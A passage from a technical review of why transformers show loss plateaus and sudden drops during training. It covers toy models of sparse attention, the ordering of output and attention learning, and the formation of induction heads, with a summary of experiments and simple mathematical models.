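### The waiting time in a toy model

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping softmax and removing the queries and keys. The input is a sequence of T random vectors with d numbers each, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector, W*x_T. The model learns one attention score per position and a matrix W, which it applies to the attention-weighted average of the vectors. To succeed, it must attend to the last position and make W equal to W*.

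Two numbers are enough to follow the training. One is w, which measures how far W has moved towards W*; it starts at 0, and the target value is √d. The other is g, the gap between the score of the last position and the scores of the rest, which also starts at 0. The attention on the last position is

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e⁻ᵍ)

and this is 1/T at the start. Early in training the loss is approximately

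L ≈ ½ − αw/√d

For small g, α is close to (1 + g)/T. Gradient descent in very small steps then gives

dw/dt = (1 + g)/(T√d)

dg/dt = w/(T√d)

At the start w is 0, so g gets no signal. The signal to w is weak because the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the average. As w grows, g begins to grow too, which speeds up w. With λ = 1/(T√d), the solution is w = sinh(λt) and g = cosh(λt) − 1. When w reaches 0.1, g is only 0.005.

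Putting this solution back into the loss gives the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε:

t ≈ (T√d/2) · ln(2εT√d)

Longer sequences and larger vectors therefore both lengthen the plateau. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues found that its length was proportional to T^0.99 · d^0.49, without the logarithm. The logarithm is missing because the formula's approximation holds only while g is small. As g gets larger, softmax makes the attention grow exponentially with g, so the plateau ends sooner than the formula predicts.

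Keeping the exponential, with α ≈ eᵍ/T, changes the two equations to dw/dt = λeᵍ and dg/dt = λweᵍ. Dividing one by the other gives g = w²/2, and the total wait becomes

t ≈ T√d ∫₀^∞ exp(−w²/2) dw ≈ 1.25 · T√d

For T = 512 and d = 64, this comes to about 5,100 units of time. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the wait would be about 510,000 steps.

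The loss takes about 5,600 units to fall by 80% according to the law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to their simulations, and about 18,000 according to the logarithmic formula.

In the same equations, the loss falls by 80% in about 50 units if attention is correct from the start, and in about 530 if W is correct from the start and only attention has to learn. Attention takes longer to learn than W, but most of the 5,600 units come from having to learn both together. The first figure agrees with the fast learning that Gopalani and Hu saw with frozen attention. But starting with a correct W cuts the time by 90% here, whereas they saw no obvious speedup from starting with a trained feed-forward layer. The mismatch in vector formats may explain the difference.

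Full transformers follow the same trends with different exponents. When the relevant vector's position varied and a marker identified it, the plateau of a two-layer transformer trained with Adam grew as d^1.29 · T^0.80. In smaller tests, doubling the sequence length multiplied the plateau's length by about 1.5 when the relevant position varied and by 1.2 when it was fixed. Plain stochastic gradient descent was up to almost a hundred times slower than Adam on the hardest versions of the task. Adam therefore helps a great deal with small gradients but does not remove the plateau.

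### Output weights before attention

In the toy model, W has to improve before attention gets any signal. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that this order is necessary in a related case, where a one-layer transformer has to decide whether a sequence of any length contains a particular symbol. The attention weights determine how much each symbol counts, and the output weights turn the weighted average into an answer.

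Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the output weights and the attention weights separately. Taking one gradient step on the output weights, then one large step on the attention weights, then training the output weights further is enough to learthe task for any target symbol. If the attention step comes first, the method fails for at least one target symbol, however large the step and however well the output weights train afterwards. This is because moving attention towards the target symbol doesn't improve the prediction until the output weights treat that symbol differently from the others.

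With 50 symbols, the output-first schedule reached 100% accuracy on test sequences and the attention-first schedule reached 76%. Training only the output weights gave 86%, and training only attention gave 50%, which is chance. Ordinary training of both sets together also moved the output weights first. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) reports a similar order in deeper models, proving that if all weights start at zero, the first gradient step leaves the attention and value weights at zero.

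The output-first schedule matched ordinary training on five of the six tasks that Han and Ghoshdastidar tried. On the sixth, where two target symbols both had to appear, it reached 93%, compared with 94% for training attention alone and 99% for ordinary training. This model had four heads with random output weights, and some of those weights may have favoured a target symbol by chance, which would give attention a useful signal from the start. If so, the order should matter less in wide networks. The proof shows which part must learn first, but it doesn't predict how long the second part will take.

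### Repetition within and across sequences

The toy model predicts that repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, uniform attention already gives it a total weight of B/T instead of 1/T. Both W and the attention scores then get a signal B times as strong, so the plateau should be B times shorter. In simulations, its length was proportional to B^−0.99, almost exactly as predicted. In the two-layer transformer, the exponent was −0.80, so four copies cut the plateau to about a third of its length with one copy.

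Repetition across sequences works differently. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant vector with one fixed vector in a fraction p of the training examples. The wait is then proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, repeating the vector in half of the examples makes the plateau about four times shorter. The model quickly learns what W should do with that one vector. Attending to the right position then lowers the loss, so attention shifts towards that position, which speeds up learning for all the other vectors. The plateau is shorter even on test data with no repeated vector.

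They found the same two effects on associative recall, where the model sees pairs of tokens and must give the partner of a queried token. A transformer can solve this with an induction head. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. Too much of either made the model perform poorly on data without repetition. For example, if the queried token usually appears several times, a model can often answer correctly by picking the most frequent partner.

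Sequence length also mattered more on this task. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau 4.8 times longer. A small mathematical model of induction heads predicts quadratic growth, which would have made it 4 times longer. Zucchet and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the transformer must learn two attention patterns together, but they did not test this.

### Context length, sparsity and the number of heads

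Baherwani and colleagues varied the attention pattern. Their parity task uses 32-bit sequences in which each of the last 16 bits is the parity of three of the first 16, and the choice of three stays fixed throughout a training run. The overall loss of a one-layer transformer with eight heads fell in a series of sudden drops, each from learning a particular output bit. In one case, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to the correct three positions between steps 2,500 and 3,000. The order in which the model learned the output bits varied with the random seed.

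The task was hardest when the number of original bits in each parity was in the middle of the range. With 8 bits in the sequence's first half, the model could learn every version. With 16, it struggled most when each parity used about half of them. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each parity used a single bit or all of them. The number of possible patterns gives the same ordering. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Using all the positions is a special case, because attention starts out almost uniform and hardly needs to change.

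Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions made learning smooth and nearly instant. When each parity used 8 of 16 bits, an ordinary model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus finished in under 1,000. On this task, however, the correct positions are nearly the whole rule, because a model that attends to them only has to compute the parity.

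In a second, fairer test, a row of coloured cells changes over time, and each cell's new colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Each sequence follows one of 256 rules, which the model must infer from earlier rows. The plateau grew with the length of the row, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus for attending to the correct three cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length, even though the bonus gave no information about the rule. Batches with longer rows also contained fewer sequences, which could have lengthened the plateau, but this could not explain why the plateau stopped growing with row length when the bonus was added.

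More heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so with more heads, one is more likely to find it early. A transformer with 128 heads of dimension 1 could still learn the parity task, but it was slow on the coloured cells, probably because such small heads cannot carry enough information about the rule.

Other experiments cast some doubt on the idea that heads search independently. When Zucchet and colleagues doubled the number of heads in their two-layer transformer, the plateau became about 12% longer, although they did not adjust the learning rate for each size. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, 2026) trained three heads on sequences where the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, with some groups mattering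 more than others. All three heads first learned to attend to the most important group. Later, one head moved to the second group and another to the third.

Small random differences between the heads made this separation possible. Yüksel and colleagues found that smaller starting weights slowed the separation, and that with identical heads the model never got past the first group. Extra heads are therefore most likely to help when a task has many equally important patterns, as the parity task does. When one pattern dominates, the heads tend to duplicate each other for a while.

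Baherwani and colleagues also trained MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using learned weights that do not depend on the content. It learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the coloured cells. This suggests that much of the transformer's delay on the parity task comes from how attention finds positions rather than from the parity itself.

### Moving attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints

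Baherwani and colleagues then tested the bottleneck in language models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated string, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

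For each successful run, the researchers found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one before it. They ran both on the same text and copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the improvement. One of these heads attended to the preceding token and another to the token the model needed to copy. The same method worked on three other tasks, including completing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

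This is the best evidence so far that attention limits specific skills in real language models. Just before the jump, the rest of the network could already use the right pattern. But neighbouring checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, and the experiment does not show that the other layers had been ready for long. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example they used to measure the improvement. On the copying task, the top heads for different examples overlapped only partly, though more than chance would predict. Whether the result holds for larger models and harder skills is unknown.

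### Training on several tasks at once

Training a transformer on more tasks can help it learn each one faster. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers to infer a function from examples in the input and apply it to a new case. Each kind of function counts as a task. The table gives the average number of steps before the plateau ended.

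| Tasks trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two hidden inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The batch size stayed the same, so with six tasks only a sixth of each batch was linear regression. The model left the plateau after training on less than a hundredth as many linear-regression examples as it needed when linear regression was the only task.

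During the plateau, the models recognised the kind of function in the examples but ignored which particular function it was. They gave the best single answer for that kind of function, which is another partial solution. Kim and colleagues propose that learning takes so long because the models must find some structure that the tasks share, and that training on several tasks together makes it easier to find. In support of this, a model that had just left the plateau on one task usually had a much shorter plateau on the next.

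It is unclear what the shared structure is. It is not simply an induction head, because training first on a lookup task that an induction head can solve did not shorten the later plateaus much. It may not be an attention pattern either, because Kim and colleagues saw the same speed-up in a small feed-forward network and in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures without ordinary attention. However, adding other tasks did not speed up learning on sequences produced by random automata, even though adding those sequences sped up learning on the other tasks.

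The theory of Kwon and colleagues covers a simple version of this effect. They compare two tasks that share some directions with a single task that covers the same directions evenly. The shared directions get twice the signal of the others, so the layer learns them first, and the larger value weight then speeds up the rest. If κ is the fraction of each task's directions that the two have in common, the wait changes by a factor of about

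(1 + κ)/(1 + √κ)

This is lowest at κ ≈ 0.17, where the wait is 17% shorter. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but greatly underestimates its size, since linear regression became almost nineteen times faster with six tasks.

This theory also helps reconcile the seemingly conflicting findings that repetition shortens plateaus and that diversity shortens them. In this theory, diversity helps because some directions appear in every task and so occur more often than the rest. This is similar to repeating one vector across training examples. Kwon and colleagues point out that "task diversity" can also mean the number of different functions of the same kind, and results about one meaning do not automatically apply to the other.

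A shared head start may also help language models. Baherwani and colleagues briefly trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on text. The models learned to complete a repeated word earlier, even counting the extra training, but showed no consistent gain in completing numbered lists. The evidence is only suggestive because the experiment used four random seeds.

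### Patterns of equal length that take different times

Sequence length and sparsity cannot fully explain how long the plateau lasts. Gopalani and Hu also trained transformers to copy or reverse a list of 16 numbers. Each output in these tasks depends on just one input, so the attention pattern is even sparser than for the moving-window sum, yet the plateaus were very brief.

A likely difference is how soon the model benefits from partly correct attention. In copying, a little more attention to the right number immediately makes the right answer more likely. For a sum modulo 17, knowing one of the two numbers still leaves 16 answers equally likely, so attending to it alone barely helps. The parity task has the same difficulty, as did comparing the digits in Hoffmann and colleagues' images.

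The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues leaves this out, because its target is a linear function of a single vector and any extra attention to that vector helps. The proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar also concerns a single symbol. Their output-first schedule solved one task that requires comparing the first and last symbols of a sequence, but they have no proof for that case. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learns slowly on algorithmic tasks and how the speed of learning depends on the task's complexity.

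## Induction heads and the parts that must form together

An induction head needs another attention head in an earlier layer to work. Until both exist, neither lowers the loss by much, so the gradient towards either one is weak. Induction heads are the clearest example of an abrupt change in ordinary language-model training, and they are simple enough for researchers to study part by part.

### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

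Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and A appears again later. An induction head makes B more likely as the next token. In the standard circuit, this takes four steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of B attends to the position before it and copies the identity of A into B's residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, which is the second A.
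3. It forms the key for each earlier position from what the previous-token head wrote there. The key at B's position therefore matches the query, and most of the attention goes to B.
4. The value at that position carries B itself, and the head's output raises the score of B as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training. It needs two layers because, in a one-layer model, the key at B's position contains information about B but not about the token before it.

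In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic also describe signs of a variant in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position, and the later head attends to the position after it.

### The transition in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by giving the models random sequences of tokens that repeated once. To measure in-context learning, they took the loss at the 50th token of a text and subtracted the loss at the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then hardly changed. Its final value was similar in small and large models. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which came 1–2% of the way through training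 for the large models.

The bump in the total loss at this point is a period of faster improvement with no real plateau before it, as one would expect if copying stalls while the model keeps improving at other things. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, most of the changes were in tokens that had appeared before. The models got much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

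The timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head mixes the key of the current token with the key of the one before:

k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a learned number, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, B's key can include information about A without any previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, developed it with smeared keys, and deeper models developed it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on the head by the end of training. The smeared-key experiment changed when the heads could form, so it gives better evidence about what caused the transition.

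Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from small models. In models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They didn't run these tests on their full-scale models, and had only about 15 checkpoints of each. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with feed-forward layers, and medium but correlational for large models. They also noted that models may be learning to combine layers in general at this point, with induction heads as one of several results. Smeared keys don't rule this out, since they could help any head that uses the preceding token.

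Later work has weakened the claim for large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is a poor measure of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In 12 language models, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also reports that function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three model types it compares. Induction heads still contributed, especially to predictions late in a text.

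Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead intervened during training. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the data. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. Ignoring the tokens an induction head could predict also removed the sudden jump in the gap between the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens.

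Yet this model did nearly as well as the ordinary one on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a country's capital, scoring 19.5% against 20.6%. When the prompts contained no examples with the target answer, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% against 15.1%. The main comparison used only one training run of each kind, and the model still had some weak induction heads. But the results suggest that the abrupt transition is mostly about copying, and that other kinds of in-context learning can develop without it. The narrower claim about copying is enough for studying plateaus, because copying is the skill that appears suddenly.

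### When the heads form and which ones last

The size of a language model seems to have little effect on when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked at models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If each training step uses B sequences of C tokens, the heads begin to form after about

573,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

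steps. Doubling the context length C cuts the number of steps by about a third, although the number of tokens goes up by 30%. This seems to conflict with the results of Zucchet and colleagues, whose plateaus grew longer with the sequence. In ordinary text, however, a longer context also means more tokens per step and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues think that these benefits outweigh the harder search.

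The repetition also has to be reliable. In artificial text, no induction heads formed when B followed the second A only 10% of the time, no matter how often a second A occurred. When B followed at least 30% of the time, induction heads formed if one token in ten was a second A.

The formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens for the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides a rough check, using saved checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct position at least 50 times the attention of a baseline.

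The first checkpoints with three or more induction heads came at about 6 billion tokens for Pythia, 23 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE. These are upper limits on when the heads formed, because the checkpoints are far apart and OLMoE's first is at 20 billion. In Pythia, no head passed the threshold at 1.1 billion tokens, but one scored 125 times the baseline in a separate measurement at 2.1 billion. This timing is reasonably close to the formula's prediction of when the scores start to rise.

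The ability to copy then persists, but the heads behind it change. Only about a third of the heads that were in the circuit either when it formed or at the end of training were in it at both times. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from over 150 times the baseline, one to 3 times the baseline and the other to the baseline itself. In OLMo, no early head dropped out, but others joined later. Each circuit has only a few heads and each model comes from a single training run, so the exact fractions mean little.

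Xu tested whether the fading heads still mattered by removing them and measuring the models' accuracy on synthetic copying. In Pythia, removing them lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when the circuit had just formed but had no effect at the end of training. By then the heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text.

One of OLMoE's fading heads had instead switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it at the end still lowered accuracy on this test by 3 points, a large drop because accuracy was only 4–5% by then. Xu considers finding an earlier copy part of the induction mechanism. This step is the first in the GPT-2 variant, though not one of the four above, so the head may have been helping in a similar way.

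Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and that none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Induction doesn't seem to be essential, though, since function-vector heads also developed in the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little incentive to copy.

### A product of three parts

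A simple equation shows why parts that depend on each other can take so long to form. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and it works perfectly when their product is 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent in very small steps changes a at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc)bc

and the equations for b and c have the same form. As in Kwon and colleagues' linear attention layer, the signal for each part is proportional to the product of the other two. If b and c are both 0.01, a grows at a rate of only 0.0001. If b and c are already 1, a grows at a rate of nearly 1, which is about ten thousand times faster.

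Now let all three parts start at the same small value u₀. They stay equal, and their common value u follows

du/dt = (1 − u³)u²

While u is small, du/dt is close to u², which gives u = 1/(1/u₀ − t). The parts therefore become large after about 1/u₀ units of time. If c is already 1 and only a and b have to grow, the equation becomes du/dt = (1 − u²)u. Growth is then exponential at first, and the parts become large after about ln(1/u₀) units of time. If only a is left to learn, the equation is da/dt = 1 − a, so there is no plateau and the remaining error shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of time.

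| Parts still to learn | Early growth | Approximate escape time | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | du/dt ≈ u² | 1/u₀ | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two | du/dt ≈ u | ln(1/u₀) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| One | da/dt = 1 − a | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all three parts start at 0.01, the loss barely changes for most of the wait. After 90 units of time, each part has grown tenfold to 0.1, but their product is only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. The loss then halves within the next 9 units. If a starts at 0.1 and the other two still start at 0.01, the whole wait shrinks to about 30 units.

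Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use the same model with vectors in place of single numbers. They prove that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point with no curvature in any direction, unlike the saddle of x² − y². With single numbers, moving each of the three parts a small distance ε from zero lowers the loss by only about ε³, compared with about ε² when there are two parts.

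These equations again assume plain gradient descent. In this noise-free model, Adam would learn three parts in about the same time as one. In real training, Adam scales its steps by the total size of the gradient, including the noise between batches, so progress on a weak signal can still be slow. The product model therefore explains why a loss curve has a plateau more convincingly than it predicts how long the plateau lasts.

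### A plateau at two labels

Singh and colleagues then tested this idea on real induction heads, using handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each training sequence has two characters, each followed by its label, and then a query. The query matches one of the characters, and the model must give that character's label. The labels are random in every sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character doesn't help.

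The basic version has 50 characters and 5 labels. A fixed, pretrained image network turns each character into a vector. The transformer has two attention layers, each with eight heads, and no feed-forward layers.

Guessing among all five labels gives 20% accuracy and a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The transformer soon learned to give about equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, one of which must be the answer. That partial solution has 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2, and the loss stalled there. Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels not seen in training.

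Several heads in the second layer became induction heads during the drop in loss. Singh and colleagues measured how strongly each head did this as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the other label. Turning off the first layer's direct contribution to the output reduced the final accuracy by 0.01 points, so the answer was coming from the second layer.

### Clamping one part at a time

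Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous position.
2. The head copies the content of that position into the current residual stream.
3. The induction head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream, which they call routing.
4. The query matches the key that carries the same character.
5. The induction head copies the label at that position to the output.

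They then clamped different combinations of these computations. To clamp matching, for example, they made a second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label, starting at the first training step. The model still had to learn everything else, and gradients passed through the clamped part as usual.

They clamped activations, the numbers that the network computes for each input, because freezing trained weights gave misleading results. When they froze a finished first layer from another run, the second layer learned much faster if both runs had started from the same random weights. If the starting weights differed, the second layer first had to learn the frozen layer's format, which was also the difficulty in Gopalani and Hu's experiments with frozen layers.

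To keep the comparison simple, Singh and colleagues focused on the circuit with a single second-layer head, which shows the plateau on its own. The table gives the results for each clamp.

| Clamped | Still to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Attention to the previous position only | Everything else | Much the same |
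| All previous-token copying | Matching and label copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 sequences |
| Label copying | Previous-token copying and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 sequences |
| Previous-token copying and label copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Label copying | Smooth exponential fall |

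They conclude that three subcircuits interact. These are previous-token copying, which consists of the first two computations; matching, which includes the routing of queries and keys; and label copying, which includes the routing of values. As in the product model, the plateau disappears when only one part has to learn. They did not isolate previous-token copying in this way, so only matching and label copying have direct evidence of smooth learning.

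The importance of label copying was surprising because most earlier explanations focused on how the two heads find the right position and assumed that copying its content was easy. Perfect attention to the previous position made hardly any difference by itself, even though researchers often use this attention to track how far an induction circuit has formed.

Some of the clamps also make the task easier in other ways. With label copying clamped, the network gives practically no probability to labels outside the sequence, so it starts with the partial solution. Clamping the first layer separates two kinds of information that the residual stream normally mixes. The shorter drops may partly reflect this extra help, so the table is not a reliable measure of the sizes of the three delays.

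Clamping the matching step so that it was only partly correct supported the product explanation more directly. When one head put 70% of its attention on the correct label and 30% on the other, label copying still improved, but more slowly than with perfect attention. As the split approached 50/50, the usual plateau returned. The learning signal for label copying therefore depends on how accurate the matching already is.

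Surprisingly, the loss also fell smoothly when a head attended only to the wrong label. The network learned to copy both labels and then subtract the wrong one. The product model is similar, because two negative factors give the same product as two positive ones.

### Why snapshots can hide a smooth part

A common alternative to clamping is to save checkpoints during ordinary training and test one part of the circuit in each. Singh and colleagues gave every checkpoint a perfect matching step and measured the loss, so any remaining error should come from label copying. The loss curve still had a plateau and a sudden drop, although the model learns label copying smoothly when matching is in place from the start.

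The difference arises because label copying had been learning alongside poor matching in the saved checkpoints, so it had received almost no signal for most of the run. A checkpoint shows how much a part has learned, while a clamp shows how fast it could learn with the others in place. Comparing the two shows how much the lack of those other parts delayed its learning. But even a clamp doesn't show which part matters most in an ordinary run, because removing any one of several dependencies can shorten that delay.

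### More characters and more labels

Increasing the number of characters or labels delayed the drop in the loss. Singh and colleagues used clamping to find out why. With more characters, matching took longer to learn when the other two parts were in place, but label copying did not. With more labels, label copying took much longer to learn, but matching took no longer than before.

This makes sense, because more characters require finer distinctions between queries and keys, and more labels require more precise copying. When they clamped only previous-token copying and watched the whole induction head, adding characters and adding labels both slowed learning, so they couldn't tell the two causes apart.

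The effect of labels was less consistent in ordinary training. With some random starts, the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they didn't test this. Each part learned much faster on its own than the whole circuit did, so clamped runs might predict, using little compute, how a change in the data would affect a longer run.

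### Spare heads

The finished network had more induction heads than it needed. Turning off any one of them barely affected accuracy. Even turning off the strongest lowered it by only about 1 percentage point, because the weaker heads could together make up for its absence. But the strongest head still reached 98% accuracy with all the other second-layer heads turned off. A researcher who removes heads one at a time could easily conclude that none of them matters.

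Previous-token heads were redundant too. The first layer had three, and each could support at least one of the stronger induction heads. The best single pair of heads, one in each layer, reached 90% when the second layer's values stayed as they were in the full network.

Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one active head in the second layer. Each head could learn the task by itself, but the loss dropped later than with all eight. The strongest head in the full network also learned fastest alone. Adding any other head to it made learning almost as fast as in the full network.

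This fits Baherwani and colleagues' suggestion that with more heads, at least one is more likely to find the pattern early. In the product model, a single stronger part cuts the wait by more than two thirds. Several induction heads can also send training signals to the same previous-token head. Neither explanation accounts for the order in which the heads formed, since the second head to form in the full network was among the slowest on its own. Zucchet and colleagues' results also showed that extra heads don't always help.

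### From two layers to language models

The network in these experiments is far simpler than a language model. It reads five items at a time, always in the same arrangement, and is scored only on its final answer during training. Every example requires copying from the sequence, whereas in Şahin and colleagues' data an induction head could help with about a third of the tokens. A language model can also learn from the rest of the text, so it may form some of the necessary parts early.

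Label copying is the part most likely to differ in language models. Olsson and colleagues report that transformers trained on text have many heads that copy tokens, only some of which are induction heads. Copying may therefore be useful in these models before matching works.

In the small network, copying the label was more complicated than in the standard circuit. Five first-layer heads that were not previous-token heads helped carry the labels, and removing their contribution to the values cut accuracy to 34%. Olsson and colleagues saw less of this in their models. Language models could still have a delay in copying, but the importance of that delay on Omniglot is not good evidence of how long it would be in language models.

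Smeared keys are the closest equivalent to a clamp in language-model training. From the start of training, they provide most of what a previous-token head does, and in-context learning then appears earlier, as the product explanation predicts. The other two subcircuits have not been tested this way in language models. Baherwani and colleagues transferred attention patterns between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, but this gives little evidence about how the parts delayed each other earlier in training.

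Three parts also don't have to grow together, although they do in the product model when they start out equal. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces an induction head to three learned numbers in a minimal task and proves that they always emerge in the same order.

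## Small mathematical models of induction-head formation

In the product model, the three parts of an induction head are interchangeable, so the model cannot predict which part forms first or how the wait depends on sequence length. Several theorists have built models that are nearly as small but keep the two layers of attention with their softmax functions. The same three numbers appear, under different names, in most of them:

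- p is the extra score that a first-layer head gives to the previous token.
- m is the strength with which the second-layer head matches the query to what the first layer copied.
- c is the strength with which the output follows whatever the second-layer head retrieves.

When all three are zero, attention is uniform and the output carries no information.

### Nested softmaxes and a cliff

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a classifier. Each sequence contains eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then a query item whose label the network must predict. Accuracy on new items rose slowly and then jumped. In the slow phase, the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the sequence, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Attention to the previous token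 and attention to the correct label both appeared at the jump.

Reddy's smallest model of this network has only the three numbers. In the first layer, a label attends to the item before it with weight eᵖ/(eᵖ + N). The query's score for the correct label is m times that weight:

y = m · eᵖ/(eᵖ + N)

The query's attention to the correct label is then eʸ/(eʸ + 2N), and the loss is

L = ln(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (K − N)e^(−z′))

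with z = c(eʸ − 1)/(eʸ + 2N) and z′ = c·eʸ/(eʸ + 2N). Here z is the correct label's lead over another label in the sequence, and z′ is its lead over a label that is not in the sequence.

One exponential is nested inside another, so a modest change in the first layer can have a large effect on the second. For example, with N = 8 and m = 10, raising p from 0 to 3 increases the first-layer weight from 11% to 72% and the query's attention to the correct label from 16% to 99%.

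At the starting point, the loss has no slope in p or m and a small slope in c, equal to −(K − N)/(K(2N + 1)), or −0.044 for these values. So c grows first. The slope in m is proportional to c, and the slope in p is proportional to c times m, so c, m and p initially grow like t, t² and t⁴. Once they are large enough for the exponentials to matter, the gentle slope ends in what Reddy calls a cliff.

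In this model the partial solution helps, because guessing among the labels in the sequence makes c grow, and without c the attention layers have nothing to learn from. Reddy tested this by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every sequence. Guessing among the labels present is then no better than guessing among all labels, so the slope in c disappears. Only two of six runs learned to use the sequence properly, while the other four drifted slowly to a worse solution. The equations behave the same way when K = N, because the starting point becomes a saddle with one path down to the induction head and another to a poor minimum. The full network was also reliable when K was larger than N and unreliable when they were equal.

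Reddy also trained a model intermediate between the full network and the equations, with attention scores of a fixed form and an ordinary classifier. With just two learned attention parameters, corresponding to p and m, this model reproduced both the jump and how the full network's balance between memorising labels and reading them from the sequence depends on the training data. This is good evidence that the induction head causes the jump. The three-parameter loss is a rougher approximation because it leaves out noise and the irrelevant content that attention retrieves from the items. Reddy also notes that many language models use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, which could make c large from the start and remove the slow phase.

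### From thousands of weights to nineteen

Reddy chose the form of the attention scores by hand. Tiberiu Musat and colleagues prove in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, under strict assumptions, gradient descent produces such a form by itself. Their task again has N item-label pairs and a query, but every item, label and position is a fresh random vector of length D. A fixed matrix M turns an item's position vector into its label's position vector, which lets the model match a label to its item.

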